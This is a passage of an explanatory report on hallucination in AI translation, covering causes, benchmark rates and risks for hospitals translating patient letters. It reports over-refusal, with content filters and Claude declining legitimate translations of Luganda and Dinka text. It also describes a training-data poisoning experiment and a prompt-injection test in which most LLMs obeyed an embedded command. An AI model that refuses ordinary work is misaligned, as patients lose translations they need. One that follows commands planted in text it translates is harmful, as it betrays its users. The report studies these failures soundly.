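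The toy example above comes from this study. One Koran verse tells the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth. The standard model translated it as "Do not drive or use machines." After the additional training, the model produced "Do not apply to dleugner", in which "dleugner" is a mangled form of the German word for deniers. This translation is also bad, but readers can see that something is wrong with it.

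To see why a model continues a wrong translation, Wang and Sennrich also compared the probabilities it gave to correct translations of unfamiliar text with those it gave to random sentences from the medical test set. The correct translations were clearly more probable only for the first few tokens. After that, the two were about equally probable, so a wrong beginning carried little further penalty. This helps explain the beam search curse, because a wider search is more likely to keep a bad beginning until the rest of the sentence looks probable. With standard training, widening the search from 1 candidate to 50 raised the hallucination rate from 27–28% to 37–39%.

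Exposure bias is a tested cause of hallucination, but apparently not the largest one here. Minimum risk training removed at most about a fifth of the hallucinations, while the change in subject matter had multiplied them by more than 15.

It is unclear how far either result applies today. Guerreiro and colleagues found that M2M-100 did not consistently hallucinate more on COVID-19 material than on Wikipedia text. They suggest that training on so much web text leaves fewer subjects unfamiliar to the model. This is less reassuring for languages with little web text. In 2026, Bansal and colleagues found that medical conversation was particularly prone to hallucination in Dinka and Kanuri.

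One recent result suggests that the mismatch between training and use persists in larger systems. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports a 16.9-point gap in how NLLB-200, Meta's 200-language system, distributes its attention over the source text, depending on whether it works from its own output or from a correct translation. The analysis did not link this gap to hallucination counts.

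LLM developers now often use reinforcement learning, which also trains a model on its own output. It might reduce exposure bias in the same way, but none of these studies tests that.

### Mismatched and memorized training text

Developers collect much of their parallel text automatically from the web, and some of the resulting pairs are not translations of each other. Raunak and colleagues tested the effect of such pairs by planting them. They added 21,000 mismatched pairs to 160,000 German-English training pairs, in four different patterns, and examined the output for 21 test sentences. These are the German-to-English results:

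| Planted pairs | Output for the 21 test sentences |
|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations |
| 21,000 different sources, each with a different unrelated target | 7 hallucinations |
| 21 targets, each repeated with 1,000 unrelated sources | 9 hallucinations, with 8 outputs copied word for word from the training text |
| 21 sources, each repeated with 1,000 unrelated targets | 16 repetitive hallucinations |
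| 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | The wrong translations, reproduced exactly |

The models differed only in the planted text, which is good evidence that this text caused the invented content. The pattern with 21 repeated targets is the most relevant to real systems because the German test sentences did not appear in that model's training text. The model had apparently learned that certain English sentences were acceptable translations of almost anything. For example, it translated a German sentence about an unpleasant situation as a football player's remark about a victory.

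The damage would also have been easy to miss, because the contaminated models scored about as well as the clean one on ordinary test sentences. The clean model had a BLEU score of 33.65, and the four contaminated models scored between 33.26 and 34.03.

The experiment was very small, though, and the planted pairs made up about 12% of the training text. In the last two rows, the model had also been trained on the test sentences, paired with wrong translations. The effects were weaker from English into German, where the repeated targets produced only 2 hallucinations.

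There is some evidence of the same process in a large system, M2M-100. Guerreiro and colleagues examined its toxic hallucinations and saw the same text appear for many different source sentences. They then searched the web data behind the training set and found translations that matched those hallucinations exactly. An exact match is hard to explain in any other way, although this evidence is not experimental.

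Bad pairs can spread further when developers train one model on another's translations, a common way to make small models or compensate for scarce data. Raunak and colleagues estimated the effect with an automatic detector, which flagged 41 suspect translations in their original training text. When a model trained on clean data retranslated the same sentences, the detector flagged 120. It flagged 688 when the model had been trained with the repeated targets. The toxic hallucinations spread this way too, since SMaLL-100 produced copies of its teacher model's.

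When a translation model is trained on another model's translations, the quality of that first model seems to matter a lot. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes training small models on several alternative translations of each sentence instead of one. This reduced hallucinations for most language pairs but increased them from English into Bambara, a language of Mali that the first model translated into particularly poorly.

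Memorization is a related problem. A network can learn the general patterns of translation, or it can store a particular pair without learning much that applies elsewhere. Raunak and colleagues trained ten models on different random subsets of their data and gave each pair a memorization score:

Memorization = average score on the pair for models that trained on it − average score for models that did not

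A high value means that a model translates the sentence well only if the sentence and its translation were in its training data. The researchers took the 100 most memorized sentences and 100 random ones, then added 30 common words, one at a time, to the beginning of each sentence. At least one word caused a hallucination for 51 of the memorized sentences and 1 of the random ones.

The size of that gap depends on how they scored the translations. It was 42 to 2 with BLEU instead of a character-based score, and 8 to 4 when only an exact match counted. The highly memorized sentences were also odd, such as a German line of "mjam, mjam" translated as "gobble, gobble". Odd sentences might be both easier to memorize and easier to disrupt, so the association is strong but doesn't quite demonstrate cause.

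### Does religious training text cause religious output?

When a model turns a sentence about fever into one about prayer, the cause may be the Bible, which makes up much of the available parallel text for many low-resource languages. Bansal and colleagues report that many of the hallucinations they examined had religious themes, but they did not test where the themes came from.

The explanation is plausible given the other evidence. The same thing happened in reverse when a Koran verse was translated as a standard medical warning about driving. The planted sentences and the toxic matches also show that training text can resurface in unrelated translations.

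The link between religious training text and religious output is still an inference. Testing it directly would require training two otherwise identical models, one with the religious text and one without, and comparing their hallucinations. A simpler check would be to search the training data for the output. Outsiders can't do either with GPT-4o, which produced the sentence about prayer, because OpenAI has not released its training data. Some religious output may also come from a misread word in the source rather than from the overall balance of the training text.

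### Causes particular to LLMs

An LLM translates by continuing a text, and a translation is only one plausible continuation. After a sentence about a new television box, another would be a detail about where the buyer found it. Wu and colleagues, who built HalloMTBench, argue that the tendency to continue the text can override the instruction to translate, which would explain both invented additions and text left in the original language. Their argument fits the failures they collected, but they did not test it.

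They also found that texts under 50 characters caused hallucinations most often, and suggest that such short texts give a model too little context. The toy odds would also predict this, since a short source supplies less evidence. The rate rose again for long texts, probably because the model has trouble keeping track of the source.

Random sampling also contributes. Many LLM services choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability, instead of always taking the most probable one. Even if the right word is 20 times as likely as the wrong one, the wrong one will come up about once in 21 attempts. In 2023, Guerreiro and colleagues asked ChatGPT to try again after it hallucinated on altered text, and most of the hallucinations disappeared. But this can't be the only cause, because Wu and colleagues collected their thousands of examples with randomness set to zero.

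An LLM can also take content from the wrong part of its prompt, such as the sample translations users sometimes include to show what they want. In *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024) gave Llama-2 and Tower (a version of Llama-2 adapted for translation) five sample translations before each sentence to be translated. In one case, Tower returned an exact copy of the first sample's translation. The sentence it was supposed to translate contributed only about a quarter as much to the output as that sample's source sentence.

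They found other cases like this but did not measure how often they occurred. The first sample generally had the most influence, and additional training on parallel text made the models depend less on samples. If a clinic pastes old letters into its instructions as a guide to style, a sentence from another patient's letter could appear in the translation.

The best causal evidence on LLMs concerns a different failure, in which the model never properly starts to translate. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Translation Switch*, studied Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They used a tool called a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of separate components, or features. The procedure had four steps:

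1. Give the model 98 English sentences to translate into Chinese, and keep the features that are active for at least 60% of them. This left 1,004.
2. Keep only those that push the model's internal state in a consistent direction. This left 45.
3. Strengthen or switch off some of these features while the model translates about 900 other sentences.
4. Have another LLM judge which translations are unfaithful.

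Strengthening one feature cut the failure rate from English into Chinese from 19.15% to 10.42%. It also cut the rate for languages that had not been used to select the features, from 30.76% to 17.89% for Japanese, from 29.46% to 16.37% for Russian and from 42.48% to 29.47% for Arabic. Switching off a group of the selected features in one late layer raised the failure rate for Chinese by about 48 percentage points.

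Strengthening the feature made the model begin more often with a label such as "Translation:". In Arabic, the share of outputs with such a label rose from 46.4% to 77.1%. This seems to be part of how the feature works, since earlier tokens again influence what follows, and here the label helps by making the model more likely to continue with a translation.

The result is convincing for this model, with two limits. The researchers count output in the wrong language, empty output and refusals as hallucinations, and they do not report how much of the improvement came from each. A model that starts translating properly might still add "for seven days" to a prescription. The word "switch" also overstates the effect, since about half of the Chinese failures remained.

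Further training on 20,000 randomly chosen English-Chinese pairs did more, after which the same model failed on 3.62% of sentences. Training instead on good translations that barely activated the features lowered the rate to 0.90%. Choosing data this way also helped a larger Gemma model, but it had no clear advantage for a LLaMA model from Meta. Many of the failures in small general-purpose models may therefore come from too little training on translation, although Stap's experiments suggest that such training can weaken other abilities.

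The causes of refusals are less certain. Developers train LLMs to decline some offensive requests, which could explain the refusal to translate a complaint that contained swearing. They also train LLMs to admit when they can't do something, which could explain Claude's replies about Dinka. Both explanations are conjecture, because the studies that recorded these refusals did not vary the models' training.

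The evidence linking reinforcement learning to wrong-language output is only slightly better. In this training, a developer rewards a model for good results, such as correct answers to mathematics problems. If the reward doesn't depend on which language the model uses along the way, the model may learn to mix languages. Wu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from V3 with reinforcement learning. V3 had trouble mainly with Arabic, while R1 failed heavily on Vietnamese. The team suggests that reinforcement learning amplified the problem, and cites earlier reports of language mixing in support.

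Comparing two finished models can't establish that, because they differ in more than one respect, and here the problem shifted from one language to another. Similarity between languages is probably a separate cause. In all four commercial models whose errors Wu and colleagues mapped, requests for Portuguese often produced Spanish, and requests for Japanese often produced Chinese, which shares many characters with Japanese. Confusion with Korean, which has its own script, was much less common.

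## How often does it happen in widely used languages?

Published hallucination rates for LLM translation into widely used languages range from 0% to 84%. Both figures come from Wu and colleagues, and most of the difference is due to how researchers chose the test sentences. On a large random sample of general text, LLMs from 2024 and 2025 produced a confirmed hallucination about once every 3,000 translations.

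### From 16 million translations to 5,435 hallucinations

Wu and colleagues created HalloMTBench because leading LLMs scored 0% on the existing test sets, which other researchers had mostly built from the errors of older translation systems. They worked in four stages:

1. They randomly sampled 370,000 English sentences for each of 11 target languages, or 4.07 million in total, from a large collection of web text and from material for WMT's 2024 contest. Four LLMs translated all of them: Qwen3-Max, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.
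2. Three other LLMs (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) acted as judges. A translation went to the next stage if at least two of them flagged it.
3. Five professional linguists checked the flagged translations and labelled each hallucination by type.
4. Lead annotators reviewed 10% of each linguist's daily work and settled disagreements.

This left 5,435 confirmed hallucinations. The paper doesn't give an overall rate, but its totals imply one:

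4,070,000 sentences × 4 models = 16,280,000 translations

5,435 ÷ 16,280,000 ≈ 0.033%, or about 1 in 3,000

The target languages were Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. All of these have plenty of training text. Hallucination rates are higher in low-resource languages.

The true rate is probably above 0.033%, because the linguists saw only what the judges had flagged. Wu and colleagues report that the judges agreed with the human labels 94–100% of the time, depending on the type of hallucination. But they measured this on the 5,435 confirmed cases, which the judges had already caught, so the agreement shows that the judges were consistent but doesn't measure how many hallucinations they missed. If the judges caught half of all hallucinations, the true rate would be about 0.07%; if they caught a tenth, about 0.33%.

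The rate also excludes small embellishments, because the judges were instructed to look for "specific factual information" that was absent from the source. Vasileva and Sim, who counted additions as small as one word, found 22 in 197 English-to-Italian translations, or 11%. That figure may overstate the rate, because the sample included only translations on which translators had left comments, and people tend to comment when something is wrong. The translations also came from LLMs in 2023.

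Within HalloMTBench, the rate varied widely by language. Out of 1.48 million translations per language, Portuguese had 1,025 confirmed hallucinations (about 1 in 1,400), Japanese 784, Vietnamese 698 and Chinese only 51 (about 1 in 29,000). Some of the gap comes from Portuguese requests that produced Spanish, which is a failure but doesn't involve invented content.

The rate also varied with the length of the source text. It was highest for sources under 50 characters, at about 0.24%, or 1 in 420. It was lowest between 100 and 499 characters and rose again for longer sources. The paper doesn't make clear whether these rates count only confirmed hallucinations or everything the judges flagged, so the 0.24% may not be strictly comparable with the 0.033%.

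Instructions such as "Take one tablet twice a day after meals" and "Call your PCP if you get a rash" are each under fifty characters. A clinic that sends its software one sentence at a time could therefore be translating mostly in the riskiest length range, though these two sentences sent together would exceed it.

### Where the 33% to 58% figures come from

Wu and colleagues then used the benchmark to compare 17 LLMs. Each model translated the source sentences of the 5,435 confirmed hallucinations, and the three judges decided which new translations were hallucinated. GPT-4o mini had the lowest hallucination rate, at 33.19%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 33.53% and GPT-4o at 33.61%. Most of the others were below 58%. Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small translation model from ByteDance, was an outlier at 83.99%.

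Every sentence in this test had already made at least one LLM hallucinate, so the rates are a reasonable way to compare models but a very poor estimate of how often they fail in general. GPT-4o mini failed on about 1,800 of the 5,435 test sentences, or 33%. The same number of failures would be 0.04% of the 4.07 million sentences from which the test sentences came.

The press coverage mostly left out this distinction. *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation*, an article in the trade publication Slator, gave the range as 33% to nearly 60% under the heading "High Hallucination Rates Across the Board". It mentioned that the benchmark was a stress test, but not that the sentences had already caused hallucinations. It also said the benchmark covered omitted content, which is not one of the four types Wu and colleagues counted.

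A year later, *AI Translation Hallucination Hits 60%, Risks Patients* (Voss, 2026) presented the figure as a general fact about AI, opening with the claim that LLMs hallucinate in translation at rates between 33% and nearly 60%. It then described a hospital whose documents reportedly contained wrong terminology, which is a different kind of error from hallucination.

A rough check shows that the general claim can't be right. At 33%, a 20-sentence discharge letter would contain six or seven hallucinated sentences on average, and hardly anyone would use such a system. The error is partly due to the paper, which calls the results "overall hallucination rates" and concludes that susceptibility to hallucination is pervasive among even the best models.

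The ranking of the models isn't very reliable either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, two of the three best performers, were also two of the three judges, and an LLM that tends to write a certain kind of addition may also tend to accept it when judging. The test was also biased against GPT-4o mini and the other three original translators, because it included sentences on which they had failed. The top three models were less than half a percentage point apart, or about 23 sentences.

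Selection can distort less dramatic figures too. Vasileva and Sim found 54 overgenerations among 4,901 translations from WMT's 2024 contest, or 1.1%. They chose only translations with quality scores of 0 to 10, plus some with perfect scores for comparison. A different mix would have given a different percentage. The same caution applies to any annotated collection, including the HAT dataset.

### Do newer models do better?

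The models in HalloMTBench date from October 2024 to September 2025, according to the paper, so all are now old. The most detailed figures from 2026 come from Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's technical report on its latest translation models. They tested the 30-billion-parameter version and its predecessor on 5,000 real-world texts, 500 from each of ten subject areas, including medicine and law. Two LLMs judged the translations.

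| Share of texts with at least one such error | Hy-MT2 | Hy-MT3 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission or addition | 21.2% | 5.5% |
| Mistranslation | 56.0% | 31.8% |
| Wrong terminology | 28.3% | 17.9% |
| Failure to follow instructions | 16.5% | 9.8% |

The 74% fall in omissions and additions is a large improvement between two generations of one model family. The 5.5% figure includes missing content and minor faults, so it is not a hallucination rate.

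It also leaves out some fabrication. In one example, an advertisement for a food supplement mentioned a "powerful pairing" of creatine and magnesium, and the older model's Chinese version described the creatine as outstandingly effective. Zheng and colleagues list this invented health claim as a mistranslation. They also say the new model follows instructions better mostly because it no longer continues the source text on its own, so they evidently counted some additions as failures to follow instructions.

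The judging was also noisy. In a separate test on pairs of translations between English and Chinese, the two LLM judges agreed with the expert standard on which translation was better 59.9% of the time, compared with an average of 54.7% for ten human annotators.

Human evaluators also checked a set of video game translations. The share of off-target output, which usually means text in the wrong language, was 0.24% for Tencent's Hy-MT3, 0.38% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.58% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Two smaller general-purpose models had rates above 2%. Strong 2026 models therefore still produced off-target output, at least on game text, which contains many formatting tags and placeholders. Hy-MT3's first place is not surprising, because Tencent helped design the test and trained the model on game data.

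The WMT contests don't supply a general rate either. In 2025, Kocmi and colleagues used software to predict translation difficulty and kept the hardest documents for three of the subject areas. For most language pairs, annotators marked faulty passages without sorting them by type, so inventions can't be counted separately from bad word choices.

The tests have kept getting harder. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, describes the older WMT24++ test as mostly "solved" by the best systems and much easier than WMT's 2026 test. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) deliberately collects difficult examples. The failures it reports include irrelevant output from GPT-5.4 Mini and a refusal by Claude Haiku 4.5. It is explicitly a stress test, not an estimate of typical quality. The 2026 conference program, reproduced in Machine Translate's *WMT26*,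 also lists a challenge set by Vasileva on refusals, overgeneration and hallucination.

This is a sensible way to find remaining weaknesses, but it makes published failure rates hard to compare over time. If tests get harder as models improve, the reported rate can stay level while ordinary users see fewer errors. None of these 2026 sources measures fabrication on a random sample of ordinary text, so the figure of 1 in 3,000 is still the most useful starting point for widely used languages. The best current models may well do better.

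### What the rate means for a hospital

Suppose a hospital sends out 5,000 discharge letters a year, each 20 sentences long, and uses an LLM to translate all of them without human review. That makes 100,000 sentences. The expected number of hallucinations is the number of sentences multiplied by the rate:

| Assumption | Rate | Expected cases per year |
|---|---|---|
| All letters are in Chinese | 0.0034% | 3 |
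| Average of the 11 languages | 0.033% | 33 |
| All letters are in Portuguese | 0.069% | 69 |
| Every sentence has the peak rate for short text | 0.24% | 240 |

At the average rate, about one letter in 150 would contain a hallucination. A government agency translating a million sentences would expect about 330 cases. These are estimates for the older models on general text, and they include only the hallucinations that the judges caught.

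Some of the 33 would not mislead a patient, because they would be in the wrong language or repeat one word over and over. The mix of types depends on the model. Based on the types of hallucination found for each model, Qwen3-Max would produce about 23 extraneous additions a year and GPT-4o mini at most 10, if both had the average rate.

A hospital would struggle to discover any of this from a small trial. If the rate is p and errors occur independently, the chance of seeing no hallucinations in n sentences is:

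P(none) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system hallucinates in 0.033% of sentences, a hospital that paid a translator to check 1,000 sentences would have about a 72% chance of finding no hallucinations, and might conclude that the system doesn't hallucinate. It would need to check about 9,000 sentences to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### Why errors cluster in certain inputs

Real errors are concentrated in particular sentences, not spread evenly as these calculations assume. The often misquoted 33% figure is good evidence of this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o produced none of the original hallucinations in HalloMTBench, yet each failed on about a third of the sentences on which other models had hallucinated, roughly 1,000 times the average rate. Some of these failures may be mistakes by the judges, since no linguists checked this round, but it is unlikely that most are.

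So a sentence that makes one model hallucinate is unusually likely to make another hallucinate too. Switching to a second model would often help, but it wouldn't be a dependable fix.

Features of the source text other than shortness also seem to make problems more likely. Vasileva and Sim found that models refused to translate some text because it contained vulgar language, threats or copyrighted material. Vulgar language and threats could easily appear in a patient's account of an assault. *Last Translation Benchmark* includes an otherwise simple text with an embedded command. Most LLMs either ignored their translation instructions or carried out the command.

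Kocmi and colleagues report that the best systems in 2025 still struggled with non-standard text, and that transcribed speech was the hardest material, probably because the automatic transcripts contained errors. Hurried clinical notes full of abbreviations could cause similar difficulty, so a hospital that translates them should probably expect a higher hallucination rate than one that translates edited leaflets.

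When text is repeated, hallucinations can cluster even if the average number stays the same. Suppose the hospital's 100,000 sentences are really 500 standard sentences, each used 200 times, and the software always translates the same source the same way. The expected number of hallucinations is still 33 a year, but there is only about a 15% chance that any occur. If at least one standard sentence is affected, the same invented instruction goes out 200 times.

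In that situation, a translator could check all 500 sentences once and reuse the approved versions. This doesn't work for letters written individually for each patient, because most of their sentences are new.

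## How often does it happen in low-resource languages?

Hallucination is much more common in low-resource languages, but the main recent study describes it without measuring how often it happens. In the largest count, from 2023, Meta's M2M-100 models hallucinated in 11% to 15% of low-resource translations on average. The closest figure for a current LLM comes from four people who rated its English translations from Dinka and found critical errors in 38% to 60% of the sentences, though not all of those errors were hallucinations.

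### The 2023 counts

Guerreiro and colleagues tested three sizes of M2M-100, and the compact SMaLL-100, on 2,009 Wikipedia sentences in each of 64 translation directions between English and 32 other languages. They used software to look for detached and oscillatory hallucinations.

| Model | Low-resource, average | Low-resource, median | Mid-resource, average | High-resource, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
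| M2M-100, small | 15.2% | 2.9% | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| M2M-100, medium | 12.5% | 1.4% | 0.11% | 0.010% |
| M2M-100, large | 11.2% | 2.2% | 0.03% | 0 |
| SMaLL-100 | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.005% |

The low-resource group contained Asturian, Azerbaijani, Croatian, Occitan, Pashto, Swahili, Tamil and Welsh. It is only mildly low-resource compared with Dinka or Kanuri, since it includes Croatian, an official language of the European Union.

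The medians are far below the averages because a few directions produced most of the hallucinations. In half of the 16 low-resource directions, the large model hallucinated in at most 2.2% of sentences. The average was 11.2%, so the other eight directions must have averaged at least 20%. English into Tamil was probably among the worst, since the large model's translation score was below 4 out of 100, lower than the small model's. The average rate for low-resource languages is therefore a poor guide to the rate for any particular language.

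Even at the median rate of 2.2%, a 20-sentence discharge letter would have about a 36% chance of containing at least one hallucination, if errors occurred independently. At the rate of 1 in 3,000 found for LLMs in widely used languages, the chance would be under 1%. This comparison is rough because the two rates come from different models and detection methods.

The 2023 rates probably understate fabrication. Guerreiro and colleagues set their detectors to flag only clear cases and discarded possible hallucinations that scored well on other automatic measures. A prescription translated accurately except for an added "for seven days" would almost certainly not have counted as a hallucination.

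The models hallucinated even more often for some pairs that don't include English, because they had been trained on little or no parallel text for those pairs. The medium model hallucinated in nearly half of its translations from Romanian into Armenian and from Afrikaans into Zulu. Afrikaans and Zulu are both official languages of South Africa, so a clinic there could easily need to translate from one into the other.

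Some hallucinations also contained toxic language, mainly in translations from English into low-resource languages. More than one in eight of the Tamil hallucinations contained a word from a list of toxic terms. An English-speaking sender would not be able to tell that this had happened. Using a larger model did not reliably reduce the problem.

The researchers included ChatGPT only in a narrower test, in which they made small changes to sentences that all the systems could already translate. In low-resource languages, it hallucinated in about 0.06% of cases, compared with 0.3% for the large M2M-100 model. This is weaker evidence in ChatGPT's favor than it looks, because the test left out the sentences that were hardest to translate. The researchers excluded Tamil entirely because too few of its sentences had passable translations.

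When ChatGPT did fail, its output could be strange. Given a sentence about the everyday use of Italian and the religious use of Latin, with a stray "or" at the start, it produced a Croatian sentence about mysterious figures hiding behind a "Spartacist Alliance". In a Lithuanian example, it wrote out an instruction to translate the sentence but left the sentence in English.

### Does medical text make it worse?

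In a 2023 study by Guerreiro and colleagues, translation into or from low-resource languages produced hallucinations less often, on average, for pandemic-related sentences than for Wikipedia sentences. The pandemic-related sentences came from TICO-19, a collection that translators produced in 2020. Swahili and Pashto were the only low-resource languages in this part of the study. For these, the small model hallucinated in 6.3% of the TICO-19 sentences and 7.8% of the Wikipedia sentences, while the large model did so in 0.6% and 1.0%.

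But these averages are a poor guide to conversations between doctors and patients. Only 104 of the 2,100 test sentences in TICO-19, about 5%, come from medical conversations, while most of the others come from Wikipedia and research articles. In 2026, Bansal and colleagues looked at the conversations in TICO-19 separately and reported many cases in Dinka and Kanuri where a system hallucinated its entire output for them. Such failures would be hard to see in an average over all 2,100 sentences.

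### Are current systems usable?

Bansal and colleagues wanted to know whether today's systems are good enough for the next pandemic. They tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. They then sorted each system's average scores for each language and direction into three levels:

- **Usable:** above 30 on BLEU and above 45 on chrF++
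- **Borderline:** above only one of these thresholds
- **Unusable:** above neither

The researchers acknowledge that the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. They compared the thresholds with human ratings of seven sets of English translations, and the ratings suggested that a BLEU score of about 23.5 would be enough. Some borderline systems may therefore be usable, at least for translation into English. The researchers did not check the thresholds for translation out of English.

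The charity Translators without Borders, which helped choose the languages, marked some as priorities because of translation requests during the pandemic or their importance to aid organizations such as the Red Cross. The test included 19 of these, counting two varieties each of Kurdish and Tigrinya. Most had at least one usable system for translation into English, but only Khmer and Lingala had one for translation from English.

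Even those two results are doubtful. Khmer doesn't put spaces between words, so the researchers had to score it by character, and they warn that this tends to inflate scores. For Lingala, only Microsoft's service passed, with a BLEU score of 44, while every other system scored below 16. A lead that large could mean that Microsoft has much better Lingala data, or that some of the test sentences were in its training data. Bansal and colleagues raise the second possibility for certain very high scores in other languages.

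The number of priority languages that a system could usably translate into English ranged from 6 for Claude to 13 for Gemini, with Google and Microsoft at 12 each, both GPT-5.4 models at 10 and GPT-4o at 7. No system was usable in either direction for Dinka, Kanuri, Kinyarwanda, Nigerian Fulfulde or Eritrean Tigrinya. Among the African languages tested, only Arabic, Lingala and Swahili had usable translation in both directions.

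Larger LLMs might do better than the small, cheap versions in this test, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini had similar scores. Allowing more reasoning didn't obviously help either. When the researchers switched it on for GPT-5.4-mini, translation into low-resource languages became slow and expensive and often produced no output.

### Critical errors in Dinka

Bansal and colleagues had four raters judge the same 42 Gemini translations from Dinka into English. Depending on the rater, 16, 22, 23 or 25 of them (38% to 60%) received the lowest rating, for a critical error. Three of the raters considered only 19% of the translations usable. For Gemini's translations from Hindi, three raters found no critical errors and the fourth found one in 42 sentences (2.4%).

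The small sample leaves a margin of error of about 15 percentage points on each rater's figure, but the contrast is large enough that this hardly matters. The raters also agreed fairly well overall.

It is harder to say how many of the critical errors were hallucinations. The raters compared each machine translation with the original English sentence, which a human had translated into Dinka. They did not see the Dinka text, and the researchers assumed none of them could read it. If the human translator had changed or dropped something, a faithful machine translation would have looked wrong. This could explain some of the low ratings, but probably not for half the sentences in the sample.

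### What the hallucinations look like

Bansal and colleagues also read some of the LLMs' worst translations into English and published examples. They chose these to illustrate types of error, so the examples can't show how often such errors occur.

In some cases, the translation kept nothing of the original. GPT-5.4 translated a Kanuri sentence about time limits on surveillance powers as a remark that people have ten fingers and ten toes. With Nigerian Fulfulde, GPT-4o replaced "since you have a fever" with a request to prepare a prayer mat, while several of Gemini's translations mentioned a "frog" instead of a fever. A nurse who saw "frog" repeatedly could eventually work out what it meant, but could not tell from the sentence about prayer that anyone had a fever.

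In another output, Gemini kept only the word "Panama" from a Kanuri sentence saying that the country had required people to wear face masks outdoors. It wrote instead about the Panama Papers, the 2016 leak of offshore financial records, and explained how rich people hide assets and use shell companies to avoid tax. Much of this is true, so checking the translation against the news would not expose the error. A reader would have to compare it with the source to see that the public health rule was missing.

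Some otherwise recognisable translations also contained additions. One Dinka sentence meant that several large cities were offering drive-in tests as of 19 March. Gemini's version was that many people were tested on the 19th, followed by the addition that "they were all remembered in prayer." A health worker could probably discard that ending, but would find it much harder to discard an invented detail about where to get tested.

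The most worrying examples stayed on the subject of the source text. In the English original of one Dinka sentence about protective equipment, the World Health Organization (WHO) did not recommend coveralls. In Gemini's translation, the WHO had not yet approved masks for preventing the spread of COVID-19. The translation keeps the organization, the disease and the negation but changes the item of clothing. It reads like an ordinary news report and attributes false advice to the body readers would be most inclined to trust.

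A Fulfulde sentence about the measures used to quantify mortality became "Many tricks are being used to inflate the death toll." A Dinka passage about how antiseptic soap kills germs became a statement that people "should be killed immediately" if nobody was sick. Both outputs are still visibly linked to the source, since "measures" became "tricks" and killing germs became killing people. Under stricter definitions of hallucination, they might count as severe mistranslations instead.

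Errors were fewer in languages with borderline systems, but they still occurred. Gemini turned a Lingala statement that Pakistan would not evacuate its citizens from China into an announcement that Pakistan would launch a person into space with China. In an Oromo sentence about a virus study, GPT-5.4 translated chickens correctly but replaced pigs and ducks with sheep and donkeys.

### Blocked, repeated and wrong-language output

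OpenAI's content filters blocked some sentences from being translated, often as supposed hate speech. This affected translation into English from eight languages. The highest rate was 34%, for GPT-5.4-mini on Dinka. For Lingala, the filters blocked 27% to 28% of sentences, depending on the model.

Bansal and colleagues could not tell whether the models had written something offensive or the filters had malfunctioned. Their counts suggest that both happened. In Luganda, the filters blocked 381 sentences for GPT-4o, 383 for GPT-5.4 and 386 for GPT-5.4-mini. Three models would be unlikely to invent offensive content at almost the same rate, so the filters were probably reacting to the Luganda text itself. In Nigerian Fulfulde, the filters blocked 91 sentences for GPT-5.4 and 558 for GPT-5.4-mini, even though the source text was the same, which suggests that they were reacting to what the smaller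 model wrote.

If so, the filters caught some hallucinations but suppressed a lot of good translations. Excluding the blocked sentences, GPT-5.4's Luganda scores were above both usability thresholds.

Claude's refusals were inconsistent too. It declined to translate most of the Dinka sentences into English but attempted most or all of the rest. A user who sent one of the attempted sentences first might have concluded that Claude could translate Dinka.

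Oscillatory hallucinations also occurred in the 2026 test. GPT-4o soon got stuck repeating two short words when translating a question about other symptoms into Nigerian Fulfulde, and Claude did much the same with a sentence about enzymes in the heart and liver. When Guerreiro and colleagues altered ChatGPT's source text in 2023, it produced none of the repeated characters typical of older systems, but that result evidently doesn't extend to the languages in which LLMs are weakest.

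The confusion of Kurmanji with Sorani Kurdish was more systematic, affecting every translation by GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The smaller, cheaper GPT-5.4-mini used the correct variety. An organization could catch the wrong variety by showing a single translation to a Kurmanji speaker, but it might have to check thousands of sentences to find a rare fabrication.

A check like that can go out of date quickly. Apart from the large swing in Google's Somali translations, Microsoft's chrF++ score for English into Pashto fell from 46.6 in 2023 to 37.8 in 2025 and recovered only to 39.5 in 2026. Microsoft's scores for translation out of English fell for almost every language in 2025, then mostly improved in 2026. A hospital that tested Microsoft's Pashto translations in 2023 could therefore have overestimated the quality of the translations its patients received in 2025. It is unclear from the scores whether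 hallucinations caused these drops.

### Into English or out of it?

Translation is usually worse out of English than into it, and the evidence for this is fairly consistent. In the 2023 study, over 90% of the hallucinations in the wrong language occurred when translating from English. In 2026, the best BLEU scores for English into Dinka, Kanuri and Nigerian Fulfulde were all between 4 and 6, well within the range usually considered almost useless.

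The difference in hallucination rates was less stable. The small M2M-100 model hallucinated more than three times as often out of English as into it. The medium model's rates were 4.1% out of English and 2.3% into it. The large model's rate was 3.2% out of English, and the study's other averages imply about 2.5% into it. So larger models hallucinated less out of English but slightly more into it. A possible reason is that larger models are better at producing plausible English, whether or not it reflects the source, but the study did not test this.

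There is also much less evidence about errors in translations out of English. Bansal and colleagues' human ratings and published analysis of hallucinations both cover translations into English, which the team could read. For translations out of English, they mostly had automatic scores. A BLEU score of 4 could come from fluent but invented text, garbled text or a real translation with many wrong words, and these would affect a patient differently.

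Hallucination is more common in translation out of English, but translation into English is also risky. An English-speaking reader has little reason to suspect a coherent fabrication such as the Panama Papers passage.

### Counts in single languages

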